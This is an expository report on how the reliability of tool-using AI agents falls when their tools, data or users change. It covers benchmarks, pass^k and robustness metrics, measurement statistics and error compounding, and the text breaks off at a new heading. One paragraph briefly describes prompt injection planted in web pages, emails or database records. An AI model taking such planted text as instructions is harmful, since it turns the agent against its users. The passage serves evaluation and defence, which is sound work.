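# How far the reliability of tool-using AI agents falls when their environment changes

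## Tool-using agents, reliability and changed environments

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and reads their results until a task ends. It acts by calling tools, which are functions such as a database query, a web request or a refund command. Developers mostly test agents in environments that stay the same from run to run, then deploy them where databases, tools and people change. Researchers now study how much of their tested performance agents keep after deployment.

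Suppose an agent that handles returns for an online shop did well in testing. Scores above 80% are realistic for this kind of work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, the best of sixteen runs was by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 464 of 555 tasks. After launch, an engineer renames a database field from `order_id` to `order_ref`, but nobody updates the tool that looks up orders, so it now returns an empty result and no error message. Then a customer asks to return a water bottle and forgets to give the order number. A human clerk would solve these problems in a few minutes. The agent may or may not, and its test score is a poor guide because the test didn't include renamed fields, tools that fail without an error message, or customers who leave out the order number.

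### The agent loop and what a benchmark holds fixed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from nearly the same parts as the imaginary shop: an orders table, a tool that returns delivered items, a written returns policy and a language model that plays the customer.

Handling a single return takes several passes through the agent's loop. The model receives the customer's request, the policy, and each tool's name, purpose and arguments. It responds with a message to the customer or a tool call, such as a request to list her orders. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that presents the tools and keeps the history. It runs the call and gives the model the result, which researchers call an observation. The model then reads everything so far and picks the next action. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this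 loop, which stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the same thing in symbols. If q is the user's query, a an action and o an observation, the history at step t is

h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

and the model picks its next action from a probability distribution π(a_t | h_t). Apart from what training left in the model, the history is all it has to go on.

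A benchmark keeps nearly everything in this loop fixed. The retail half of τ-bench has 115 tasks, fifteen tools and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result. The simulated customer follows a hidden instruction that sets out who she is and what she wants. To score the agent, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and checks that the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed. An agent that only reports success therefore fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

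Automatic scoring of this kind needs tasks with exactly one right answer, so Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer instruction until they were sure it was unambiguous, and ran every retail task more than 40 times with an agent to find the bad ones. This is good test design, but it also removes much of the vagueness found in requests from customers in a hurry.

### What reliability means

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average score does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A shop could send the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. An early example of inconsistency comes from τ-bench, where in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try but had only about a 25% chance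 of solving the same task on all of eight tries (a measure called pass^8).

Rabanser and colleagues took their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and divided it into four dimensions. Consistency means behaving similarly under the same conditions, and robustness means continuing to perform well when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence tracks its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. They treat all four as independent of capability. This seems only partly right, because an agent that succeeds at every task every time must also have consistent outcomes, though reliability and capability can vary separately in less capable agents.

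Handling a changed environment is mainly a matter of robustness, and a claim that an agent is reliable must also say at which tasks and in which environments. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated operating range and documented evidence. The operating range, which they call the operational envelope, specifies the intended users, the kinds of input, the assumptions about tools, and how much drift or hostility to expect.

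Whether an agent has failed can depend on how its work is scored. If the agent refunds the right bottle without asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the shop's policy, but τ-bench counts a success because the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. If the order lookup is down, no other tool can replace it, and the agent passes the case to a human, Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour. A score based only on whether the return was completed would count it as a failure.

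What a fall in the score means depends on the envelope, the range of conditions for which the shop vouched for its agent. If the shop vouched for the agent only with the database as tested, the renamed field lies outside the envelope, and the mistake was to keep using the agent without a new test. If the shop meant the agent to survive routine migrations, the same fall is a failure of reliability. Pan and colleagues hold that when a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, existing evidence is no longer valid until someone has retested the affected parts. Under this strict rule, a company that updates its tools every week would be retesting every week. Alternatively, the company could measure in advance how the agent copes with changes of a given kind, and widen the envelope to include those it handles well.

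### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which developers trained or tested an agent and those it meets later. Lv and colleagues sort the shifts that affect tool-using agents into four kinds, in a formulation they call OpenAgent. They built it to study a small model they had trained, which lost accuracy under many of the shifts, but the classification does not depend on that model.

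Shifts in user queries change what people ask for or how they phrase it. The missing order number is one example. Another, from Rabanser and colleagues, is a customer who writes "end my plan" where the test used "cancel my subscription".

Changes to a tool set vary in depth. The shallowest gives a tool a new name but leaves its function unchanged. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) isolates this level by keeping what each tool does fixed and altering the interface in one of three ways: outdated examples in the description, renamed parameters, or extra tools with overlapping descriptions that act as distractors. A deeper change alters a tool's behaviour but keeps its name. Merging two tools, splitting one, or reversing the order in which tools depend on each other is a still deeper change.

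Real tools sometimes change their behaviour while keeping the same name. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) documents cases in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. On GitHub's server, a call that creates a code repository and specifies only its name produces a private repository in version 1.4.0 but a public one in version 1.3.0. An agent that correctly followed the newer description and omitted the privacy setting would publish the code if a rollback sent its call to the older version. The tool's description at least differed between those versions. Kim and Kang also found two releases of a server for the version-control program Git that behaved differently although the relevant text was the same, so an agent could not have detected the change by reading the description.

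The best figures on how often tools change come from Liu and colleagues, who traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and removed another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. The researchers also checked remotely hosted servers and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. These are public servers, and some may have been unmaintained, so a company's internal tools could be much more stable.

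Observation shifts change what a tool call returns. For example, a tool that used to return structured data might now return a plain-text table, an error code, or nothing. Some unusual observations contain useful instructions, such as a notice that a new ID has replaced an old one. Others mean that the task is impossible and the agent should stop. Lv and colleagues stress that the agent has to tell these apart, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have to do.

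A domain shift changes the queries, tools and observations together but leaves the underlying procedure the same. For example, an agent might move from looking up addresses to registering patients at a hospital. Both jobs consist of searching, selecting and confirming, but nearly all the text on the screen is different.

These kinds of shift can overlap. A renamed database field is a tool-set shift if the agent must supply the name as an argument, an observation shift if the name appears in the records that come back, and very often both. It can also be hard to establish what conditions have shifted from. Lv and colleagues knew exactly what their model had seen in training, but nobody outside the developer knows this for a commercial model, so a researcher can say only how conditions differ from those of the test.

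### Why one change spreads

When an observation is altered at step t, it enters the agent's history, and the agent's choice at every later step depends on that history. Lv and colleagues call the resulting shifts cascading. A model that labels photographs processes each picture separately, so one blurred image does not affect how it labels the next.

In the shop, for example, the lookup might return an empty result. The agent concludes that the customer has no orders and tells her so. She assumes she used another account and gives a second email address. The agent searches there, finds an old order that also contains a bottle, and starts a return for it. Each step after the empty result is reasonable given the history, but the return is for the wrong order.

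An agent's actions also change the world, so some of these errors are permanent. τ-bench's retail rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so an agent that returns the wrong item cannot then return the right one from the same order. People may also notice such errors late. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an agentic system in which humans oversee the agent much less often than it acts.

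How far a disturbance spreads depends on how often the agent notices it, and models differ in that. The history that carries an error forward can also contain the evidence needed to correct it. An agent that reads an error message can retry, use another tool or ask the customer. An empty result is harder to recognize as an error because it looks like a valid answer.

### Changes of user and of scaffold

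Changing the user is a larger change than rewording a request because it alters every user reply in the conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing the customer with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, and these differences can change how often the agent succeeds. Some services also require the customer to operate part of the system, which researchers call dual control.

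The scaffold can change too, and the evidence conflicts on how much this matters. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven benchmarks under a single general-purpose scaffold and compared the results with the scores originally reported. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on the retail tasks, while GPT-4.1-mini rose from 48.9% to 69.3% on the telecom tasks. On τ-bench retail, GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook the much stronger GPT-4o. Something other than the scaffold may have contributed to these changes, since the study compared new runs with older published scores.

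Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found far smaller effects in a better-controlled comparison. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software faults, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the result of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run unchanged. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds stayed within 5 points. But the scaffold OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, and with another it beat one of them by 14 points on the hardest tasks. These findings probably conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues partly because Liu and Han exchanged one finished coding product for another, while Zhu and colleagues replaced prompts and call formats written for a particular benchmark with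 general ones.

A scaffold can also hide how the model itself would cope with a fault. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited a data-collection benchmark whose simulated service deliberately fails some requests. The scaffold retried failed requests and removed duplicates by itself. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the model and graded the records against the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Automatic retries are useful to a shop that runs an agent, but they keep a benchmark from measuring whether the model can handle a tool that doesn't respond.

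### Shift, randomness and attack

Agents' results vary between runs even when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which pass they used. Variation persisted at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word. Rabanser and colleagues attribute such variation to causes like rounding in parallel computation and load on the provider's servers.

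A fall of 3 points after someone renames a field is weak evidence that the new name did any harm if performance was measured only once before and once after. The comparison needs repeated runs under the old conditions to show how much results vary by chance. It also needs enough tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

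Deliberate attacks are a separate subject from ordinary faults, although they can use the same channels. In prompt injection, which Syed and colleagues describe, an attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a database record, hoping the model will take it for an instruction. The agent receives this text as it would any other unusual observation. But the attacker searches for the input that does the most damage, whereas migrations and timeouts are not chosen for their effect, so an agent that copes with ordinary faults may still be easy to fool. Rabanser and colleagues therefore limit their measurements to natural variation and incidental faults. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the envelope, since a company has to plan for both. A few cases could be either a fault or an attack. Kim and Kang note that the GitHub call that changes its meaning can go wrong through a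 routine rollback or because someone with control over routing deliberately sent it to the old version.

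## How a fall in reliability is measured

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why nobody can yet calculate that probability for an AI agent. The field has no agreed definition of failure, an agent may receive requests that nobody listed in advance, and its working conditions keep changing. Researchers instead compare success rates on a fixed set of tasks before and after a change. They can make this comparison in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two agents appears to have lost more reliability.

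### Success on repeated tries

Let p_i be the probability that an agent succeeds at task i on a single try. The average of p_i over all tasks is the ordinary success rate, often called pass@1. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, with τ-bench. It is the probability that the agent succeeds on all of k independent tries at the same task. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k tries succeeds.

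pass^k = average over tasks of p_i^k

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that comes with tests. It is little help in judging an online shop's returns desk, where pass^k is more useful because each customer gets one attempt and many customers ask for much the same thing.

Suppose two agents are given ten tasks each. The selective agent always solves eight and never solves the other two, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 80%. The selective agent's pass^4, the chance of solving a task in all four of four attempts, is also 80%, but the erratic agent's is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Pass@4, the chance of solving a task at least once in four attempts, is 80% for the selective agent and 99.8% for the erratic one.

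A change in the environment can lower single-try success and pass^4, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of four tries, by different amounts. Suppose an agent solved all ten tasks every time until an engineer renamed a database field. If the new name makes two tasks impossible, both measures fall by 20 points. If it instead makes the agent fail at random one time in five on every task, single-try success still falls by 20 points, but pass^4 falls by 59.

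In practice nobody knows p_i, and researchers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, only one of the five possible groups of four contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 20%.

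*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the power k instead overstates pass^k on average, unless the agent always or never solves the task. That calculation would give 41% here. With five runs per task, it would give the erratic agent an average pass^4 of 52%.

A worse mistake is to average over all tasks first and then raise the result to the power k, which would give the selective agent 41% instead of 80%. The calculation is still useful for comparison. GPT-4o averaged 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was 25%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

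On benchmarks that give partial credit, pass^k also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous agents, sets it at 0.75 out of 1. It also ranks models by pass^3 under other pass marks and compares each ranking with the original by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation was at least 0.89 for pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80. At 0.60 it was 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed order.

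### Consistency and robustness scores

Four of the twelve metrics in Rabanser and colleagues' suite bear directly on a changed environment: outcome consistency and three robustness ratios. Outcome consistency is

C_out = average over tasks of (2p_i − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure. That variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. The selective agent has an outcome consistency of 1.00 and the erratic agent 0.36.

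Outcome consistency can improve when an agent gets worse. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and then a change makes the task impossible. The agent now fails every time, so its consistency on that task rises from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency therefore means little without the success rate.

The score also tends to be too high when each task is run only a few times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes the expected score exceed the true one by 4p(1 − p)/5. The erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. They acknowledge that an earlier preprint misstated this calculation, so the formula should come from the 2026 conference version.

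*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 and calls the result a robustness metric. In this report's terms, the ratio measures consistency, because both rates come from runs under the same conditions. It is 1.00 for the selective agent and 0.64 for the erratic one.

For Rabanser and colleagues, robustness compares two conditions:

R = min(success rate after the change / success rate before it, 1)

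They calculate this ratio separately for three kinds of change. For fault robustness, they make tools time out or return errors. For environment robustness, they change names and formats, so that `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrites each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

The meaning of a ratio depends on how severe the test was. The fault test is milder than its stated fault rate of 20% of calls suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about a tenth of the faults reach the agent. If the experiments ran that code as printed, the agent received an error on about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would receive an error in about one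 run out of five. Even if every error caused the task to fail, the agent's fault robustness would be about 0.81.

The environment test on τ-bench is also mild because it puts a parameter's new name in the tool's description and translates that name back before running the call. An agent that reads the description therefore has the right name. In the shop, by contrast, an engineer renamed the field and nobody updated the tool.

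### What the cap hides

Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that goes from 60% to 66% after a change gets the same score as one that stays at 60%. The cap prevents the score from rewarding an agent for a bad baseline run, but it also removes gains due to chance while keeping losses due to chance. If a change had no effect on an agent, and chance moved its uncapped ratio around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.10, its capped ratio would average about 0.96, which looks like a small loss.

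The cap also produces many ties. *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives three ratios for each of 13 agents, and 17 of the 39 are exactly 1.00. A reader can't tell from a ratio of 1.00 whether the agent held steady or improved.

Any ratio, capped or not, also leaves out the agent's original accuracy. On the same page, an agent with 44.6% accuracy ranks second for robustness, with an average ratio of 0.98, while one with 83.1% accuracy ranks eighth, with 0.94. Multiplying accuracy by the average ratio suggests that after a typical change the eighth-ranked agent would still solve about 78% of the tasks and the second-ranked about 44%.

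### Why predictability and safety have their own scores

Two agents can fail the same number of tasks but differ in how easily staff can find the failures. If an agent reports low confidence on the tasks it gets wrong, staff can check those and let the rest through, but if it reports 90% confidence on everything, they can't tell which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score predictability separately. They ask each agent to state its confidence after finishing a task, average the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) across tasks, and subtract the result from 1. This is a form of the Brier score, which forecasters use. Predictability counts equally with consistency and robustness in their overall reliability score.

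Safety stays out of the overall score altogether. Their safety score is

R_Saf = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that causes a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. Averaging that 0.99 with other good scores would bury the rare disasters even deeper. Rabanser and colleagues prefer to treat safety as a hard limit that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores are. They leave it to a language model to judge the violations, which adds errors of its own.

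### The reliability surface

Real changes often come together, as when a customer words a request oddly on a day when the order system is slow. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes to measure repetition, rewording and faults jointly, with a function of three variables:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with rewording of intensity ε and faults of intensity λ

The ε scale sets how much the instruction changes. At ε = 0 it is unchanged, and at 0.1 synonyms replace some of its words. Higher levels add reordered conditions, irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The λ scale sets how often tools fail, which is 15–20% of calls at λ = 0.2 and 25–30% at λ = 0.3. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary benchmark score, and R(8, 0.2, 0.2) would be the chance of eight successes in a row with moderately reworded requests and moderately unreliable tools.

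Gupta derives three summaries from the surface. The volume is the integral of R over all three variables. The gradient shows how quickly R falls along each variable. The critical threshold is the point at which R drops below a level the user chose as acceptable.

The surface is most useful for finding changes that do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. The summaries are harder to interpret. The fault scale, λ, roughly follows a failure rate, but ε is a sum of weights that the designer assigned to kinds of rewording, so a steeper slope in λ than in ε doesn't show that faults matter more. Gupta is also inconsistent about ε = 0.2, which includes paraphrases and corrections in the experiments but not in the definition. The experiments cover only two runs per setting on 20 tasks, with ε up to 0.2 and λ at 0 or 0.2, so a volume calculated from them describes only a small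 part of the surface's range.

### Measures that show where an agent went wrong

A success rate doesn't show how an agent failed. In their OpenAgent study, Lv and colleagues combine an overall measure with several measures of what happens during a run. The overall measure, accuracy delta, is accuracy after the shift minus accuracy in the unchanged environment. It is negative when accuracy falls, and because it has no cap, it also shows improvements.

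Tool error rate is the number of invalid tool calls divided by the total number of tool calls. If it rises as accuracy falls, the agent is probably having trouble with the interface. But the rate is calculated per call, not per task, so an agent can lower it by making unnecessary valid calls. For example, adding 18 valid calls to a run with one invalid call out of two lowers the rate from 50% to 5%.

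The active exploration score measures how quickly an agent stops using a tool that no longer works:

AES = e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool. An agent that changes course after one failed attempt scores 1. A second attempt reduces the score to 0.37 and a third to 0.14. This is a harsh penalty if the fault is temporary, since retrying a call that has timed out is often the right thing to do. The score fits the permanent failures that Lv and colleagues built into their tests.

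Refusal rate is the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly declines. A task may have become impossible because, for example, a necessary tool is down and has no substitute. An agent that declined every request would score 100%, so reports should also show how often the agent declines tasks it could have done.

### How the choice of measure can reverse a ranking

Imagine that the same change reduces a strong agent from 90% to 72% and a weak agent from 40% to 28%.

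| Measure | Strong agent (90% to 72%) | Weak agent (40% to 28%) | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 12 points | Strong agent |
| Robustness ratio | 0.80 | 0.70 | Weak agent |
| Failures after the change, divided by failures before | 2.8 | 1.2 | Strong agent |

The three measures have different uses. In a shop with 1,000 returns a week, the change would cause 180 more failures with the strong agent and 120 more with the weak one, so the absolute drop is the one to use for planning extra staff. The robustness ratio shows how much of its previous ability an agent keeps. The multiple of failures matters to the people who already fix the agent's failures, because their workload nearly triples with the strong agent and grows by a fifth with the weak one. The strong agent is still far better than the weak one after the change.

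The baseline also limits how large each measure can get. The weak agent can't lose more than 40 points, and its failures can grow at most 1.7-fold because it already fails 60% of the time. The strong agent's failures can grow tenfold. When two agents have very different baselines, differences in these measures therefore partly reflect the baselines.

Statisticians often avoid these limits by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The strong agent's odds fall by 71% and the weak agent's by 42%. But readers easily mistake a percentage change in odds for a change in the chance of success. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of database-changing actions in each run with the number in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on τ-bench's airline tasks, each extra or missing action was associated with a 96% cut in the odds of success.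 Starting from a 90% chance of success, that would leave about 26%, whereas a 96% cut in the chance itself would leave about 4%.

Percentages and percentage points are also easily confused. Gupta describes a fall from 96.9% to 88.1% as an 8.8% decline, but it is a fall of 8.8 percentage points, or about 9% of the baseline. The failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%, which neither figure shows.

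### Uncertainty from few tasks and few runs

An average over tasks contains two kinds of chance. One is the luck of each run, and the other is the luck of which tasks ended up in the test. Milletarì and Kundu separate them. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the average = v / M + w / (M × N)

where v is the variance of p_i between tasks and w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). Additional runs shrink only w / (M × N).

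They illustrate this with a simulation in which an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with true success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an analyst treats the 400 results as 400 separate tasks, the standard error of the average is 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3, so a 95% interval should extend about 14 points either way instead of 5. Even with unlimited runs of each task, the standard error for an agent like this one would be about 6.5 points, because there are still only 20 tasks.

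That applies to conclusions about tasks in general. If the only question is whether a renamed field hurts performance on these 20 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the standard error in the simulation is 2.0 points. Researchers have to state which of the two conclusions they are drawing.

Researchers can measure a fall much more precisely if they use the same tasks before and after the change, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel. The same statistics apply to changes from training. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Its average success was 53.4% before and 62.7% after, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. They report a standard error of 1.1 points for the difference, compared with about 4.8 points if the two averages had come from separate sets of tasks.

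Comparing results task by task also shows changes that cancel out in the average. In the same example, the model improved on 62 tasks, got worse on 24 and stayed the same on 18. A change in an environment could likewise make an agent fail some tasks, make others easier and leave the average almost unchanged.

Ratios are especially uncertain when the baseline is low. If each of the four success rates in the table had an independent standard error of 5 points, the strong agent's ratio would be 0.80 with a standard error of 0.07, and the weak agent's would be 0.70 with a standard error of 0.15. With errors that large, the data would not show which agent is more robust.

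Small numbers of runs also make perfect results look more certain than they are. When an agent succeeds on every run of a task, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero. Yet an agent that solves a task only 55% of the time would succeed on all of five runs about one time in twenty.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from single passes in their coding experiments had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, so two passes would differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty by chance. They recommend using a power analysis to calculate in advance how many runs a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

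### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

Careful statistics can't correct for errors in a benchmark's answer key. Rabanser and colleagues, citing the audit by Cuadron and colleagues, report that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contain errors. In one airline task, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails. The retail tasks also contain errors, such as one where the key lists an exchange of an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option.

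Other tasks are ambiguous. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. The *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline tasks on Princeton's leaderboard also mentions requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates.

Such errors distort some measures of a fall more than others. Suppose an agent drops from 90% to 72% on sound tasks and always fails the 24 faulty ones. Its score on all 50 tasks would go from 46.8% to 37.4%. The absolute drop would shrink from 18 points to about 9, and failures would grow 1.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold, but the robustness ratio would stay at 0.80. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents but robustness did not reliably improve, which agrees with this simplified example. Predictability improved for nearly all the agents, because confident agents had looked overconfident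 when the old keys counted their correct answers as wrong.

A scoring fault that rewards doing nothing is more serious when a benchmark is used to measure robustness. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic scoring, found that in 24 of τ²-bench's airline tasks the correct solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that handles the task correctly. An agent whose tools had all stopped working could pass these tasks, and the measured fall in its reliability would be too small.

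Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and later studies use different versions. Rabanser and colleagues keep only the 26 sound airline tasks. *SEATauBench* uses corrected retail and airline tasks but the original telecom tasks. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so a fall calculated from a baseline on an old version and a changed-environment score on a new one would be meaningless.

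### What a report of a fall should contain

The most important numbers are the raw success rates before and after the change. Readers can calculate the absolute drop, the ratio and the growth in failures from these rates, but not from a capped ratio alone. The report should also give pass^k for a stated k in both conditions, because an agent that has become erratic can have the same average success rate as one that now always fails a few tasks.

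Researchers should report the rates along with the model and its date, the scaffold and its retry rules, the benchmark version, and the number of tasks and runs. They should describe the change just as exactly. "A 20% fault rate" is not enough if automatic retries remove most of the faults before the agent sees them. Researchers should use the same tasks in both conditions, give a confidence interval for the difference, and state whether the interval covers only those tasks or tasks of that kind in general. If some tasks have become impossible, they should score them separately and report whether the agent declined them.

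*Key Findings*, another page of the Princeton leaderboard, recommends repeating such evaluations regularly because performance can decline without anyone noticing. A result therefore describes performance only at the time of the test.

An adequate report for the shop might read like this invented example: "In November 2026 we ran our agent ten times on each of 115 return tasks, with no automatic retries, before and after renaming `order_id` in the database but not in the lookup tool. The agent could still complete every task another way. Success fell from 90% to 72%, a drop of 18 points (95% interval for these tasks: 15 to 21). Pass^4 fell from 78% to 49%. In most of the additional failures, the agent told the customer that she had no orders."

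## Theory: how small errors compound over many steps

An agent that gets 98 steps in 100 right may still be unreliable over a whole task, because a task can take dozens of steps and one wrong step may be enough to spoil the result. Theories of reliability therefore describe how errors in single steps add up. They give a first idea of how much a changed environment should reduce an agent's reliability, and how that reduction should grow with the length of the task.

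### The independent-step model

Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and that any mistake ruins the task. The probability of success is then

S(n) = pⁿ

Now suppose that a change in the environment lowers p from 0.98 to 0.95.

| Steps | Success before | Success after | Absolute drop | Robustness ratio | Growth in failures |
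|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.4% | 77.4% | 13 points | 0.86 | 2.4-fold |
| 20 | 66.8% | 35.8% | 31 points | 0.54 | 1.9-fold |
| 30 | 54.5% | 21.5% | 33 points | 0.39 | 1.7-fold |
| 60 | 29.8% | 4.6% | 25 points | 0.15 | 1.4-fold |

The absolute drop in the success rate peaks at 30 steps, then shrinks because the agent already fails most tasks before the change. The ratio of the success rate after the change to the rate before it is (0.95/0.98)ⁿ, so it falls by about 3% with each additional step. The failure rate grows by the largest factor for the shortest tasks. A researcher who compared 20-step with 60-step tasks could thus report that the longer tasks suffer less (a drop of 25 points against 31) or far more (a ratio of 0.15 against 0.54), although the change did the same harm to every step.

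The ratio worsens with length only if the change affects more steps in longer tasks. If a renamed field affects a single order lookup, the ratio is 0.95/0.98, or 0.97, whether the task has five steps or sixty.

Another way to express the same loss is the longest task an agent can manage at a given success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula

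H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The change in the example cuts this horizon from 34 steps to about 14 for a 50% success rate. Small improvements lengthen it just as sharply. An agent with p = 0.99 drops below 50% at 69 steps, and one with p = 0.995 at 139. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, since it assumes that accuracy is constant and independent across steps and that the agent never corrects its own errors.

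### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The independent-step model does not cover what happens after the first mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In imitation learning, a learner trains on recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car in a video game. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a form of imitation learning in which a language model learns to imitate recorded successful runs.

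Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's average error rate in the situations that the expert encountered. Each wrong step costs at most 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the kind of situation that appears in the recordings, so it errs at an average rate of ε.
2. The mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. Its training did not cover that situation, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.
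3. One first mistake can therefore cost up to T.
4. The chance of making a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong, a 20-step run will contain 2.0 wrong steps on average and a 40-step run 7.2. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, so on some problems the total error does grow with the square of the run's length.

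The quadratic growth applies to totals added up over the whole run, such as the number of customer records an agent corrupts, and not to a pass-or-fail score. An agent can fail a τ-bench task only once, and its chance of making any mistake in T steps is at most Tε, which grows in proportion to T. A benchmark that checks only the final result would therefore not show the quadratic growth even where it occurs.

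The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same after training. The learner's own mistakes already cause a distribution shift, and a change in the environment, such as a renamed field, adds another. This second shift can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation before it has made any mistakes, and the error rate from training then no longer holds even for the first step.

### Training on the agent's own states

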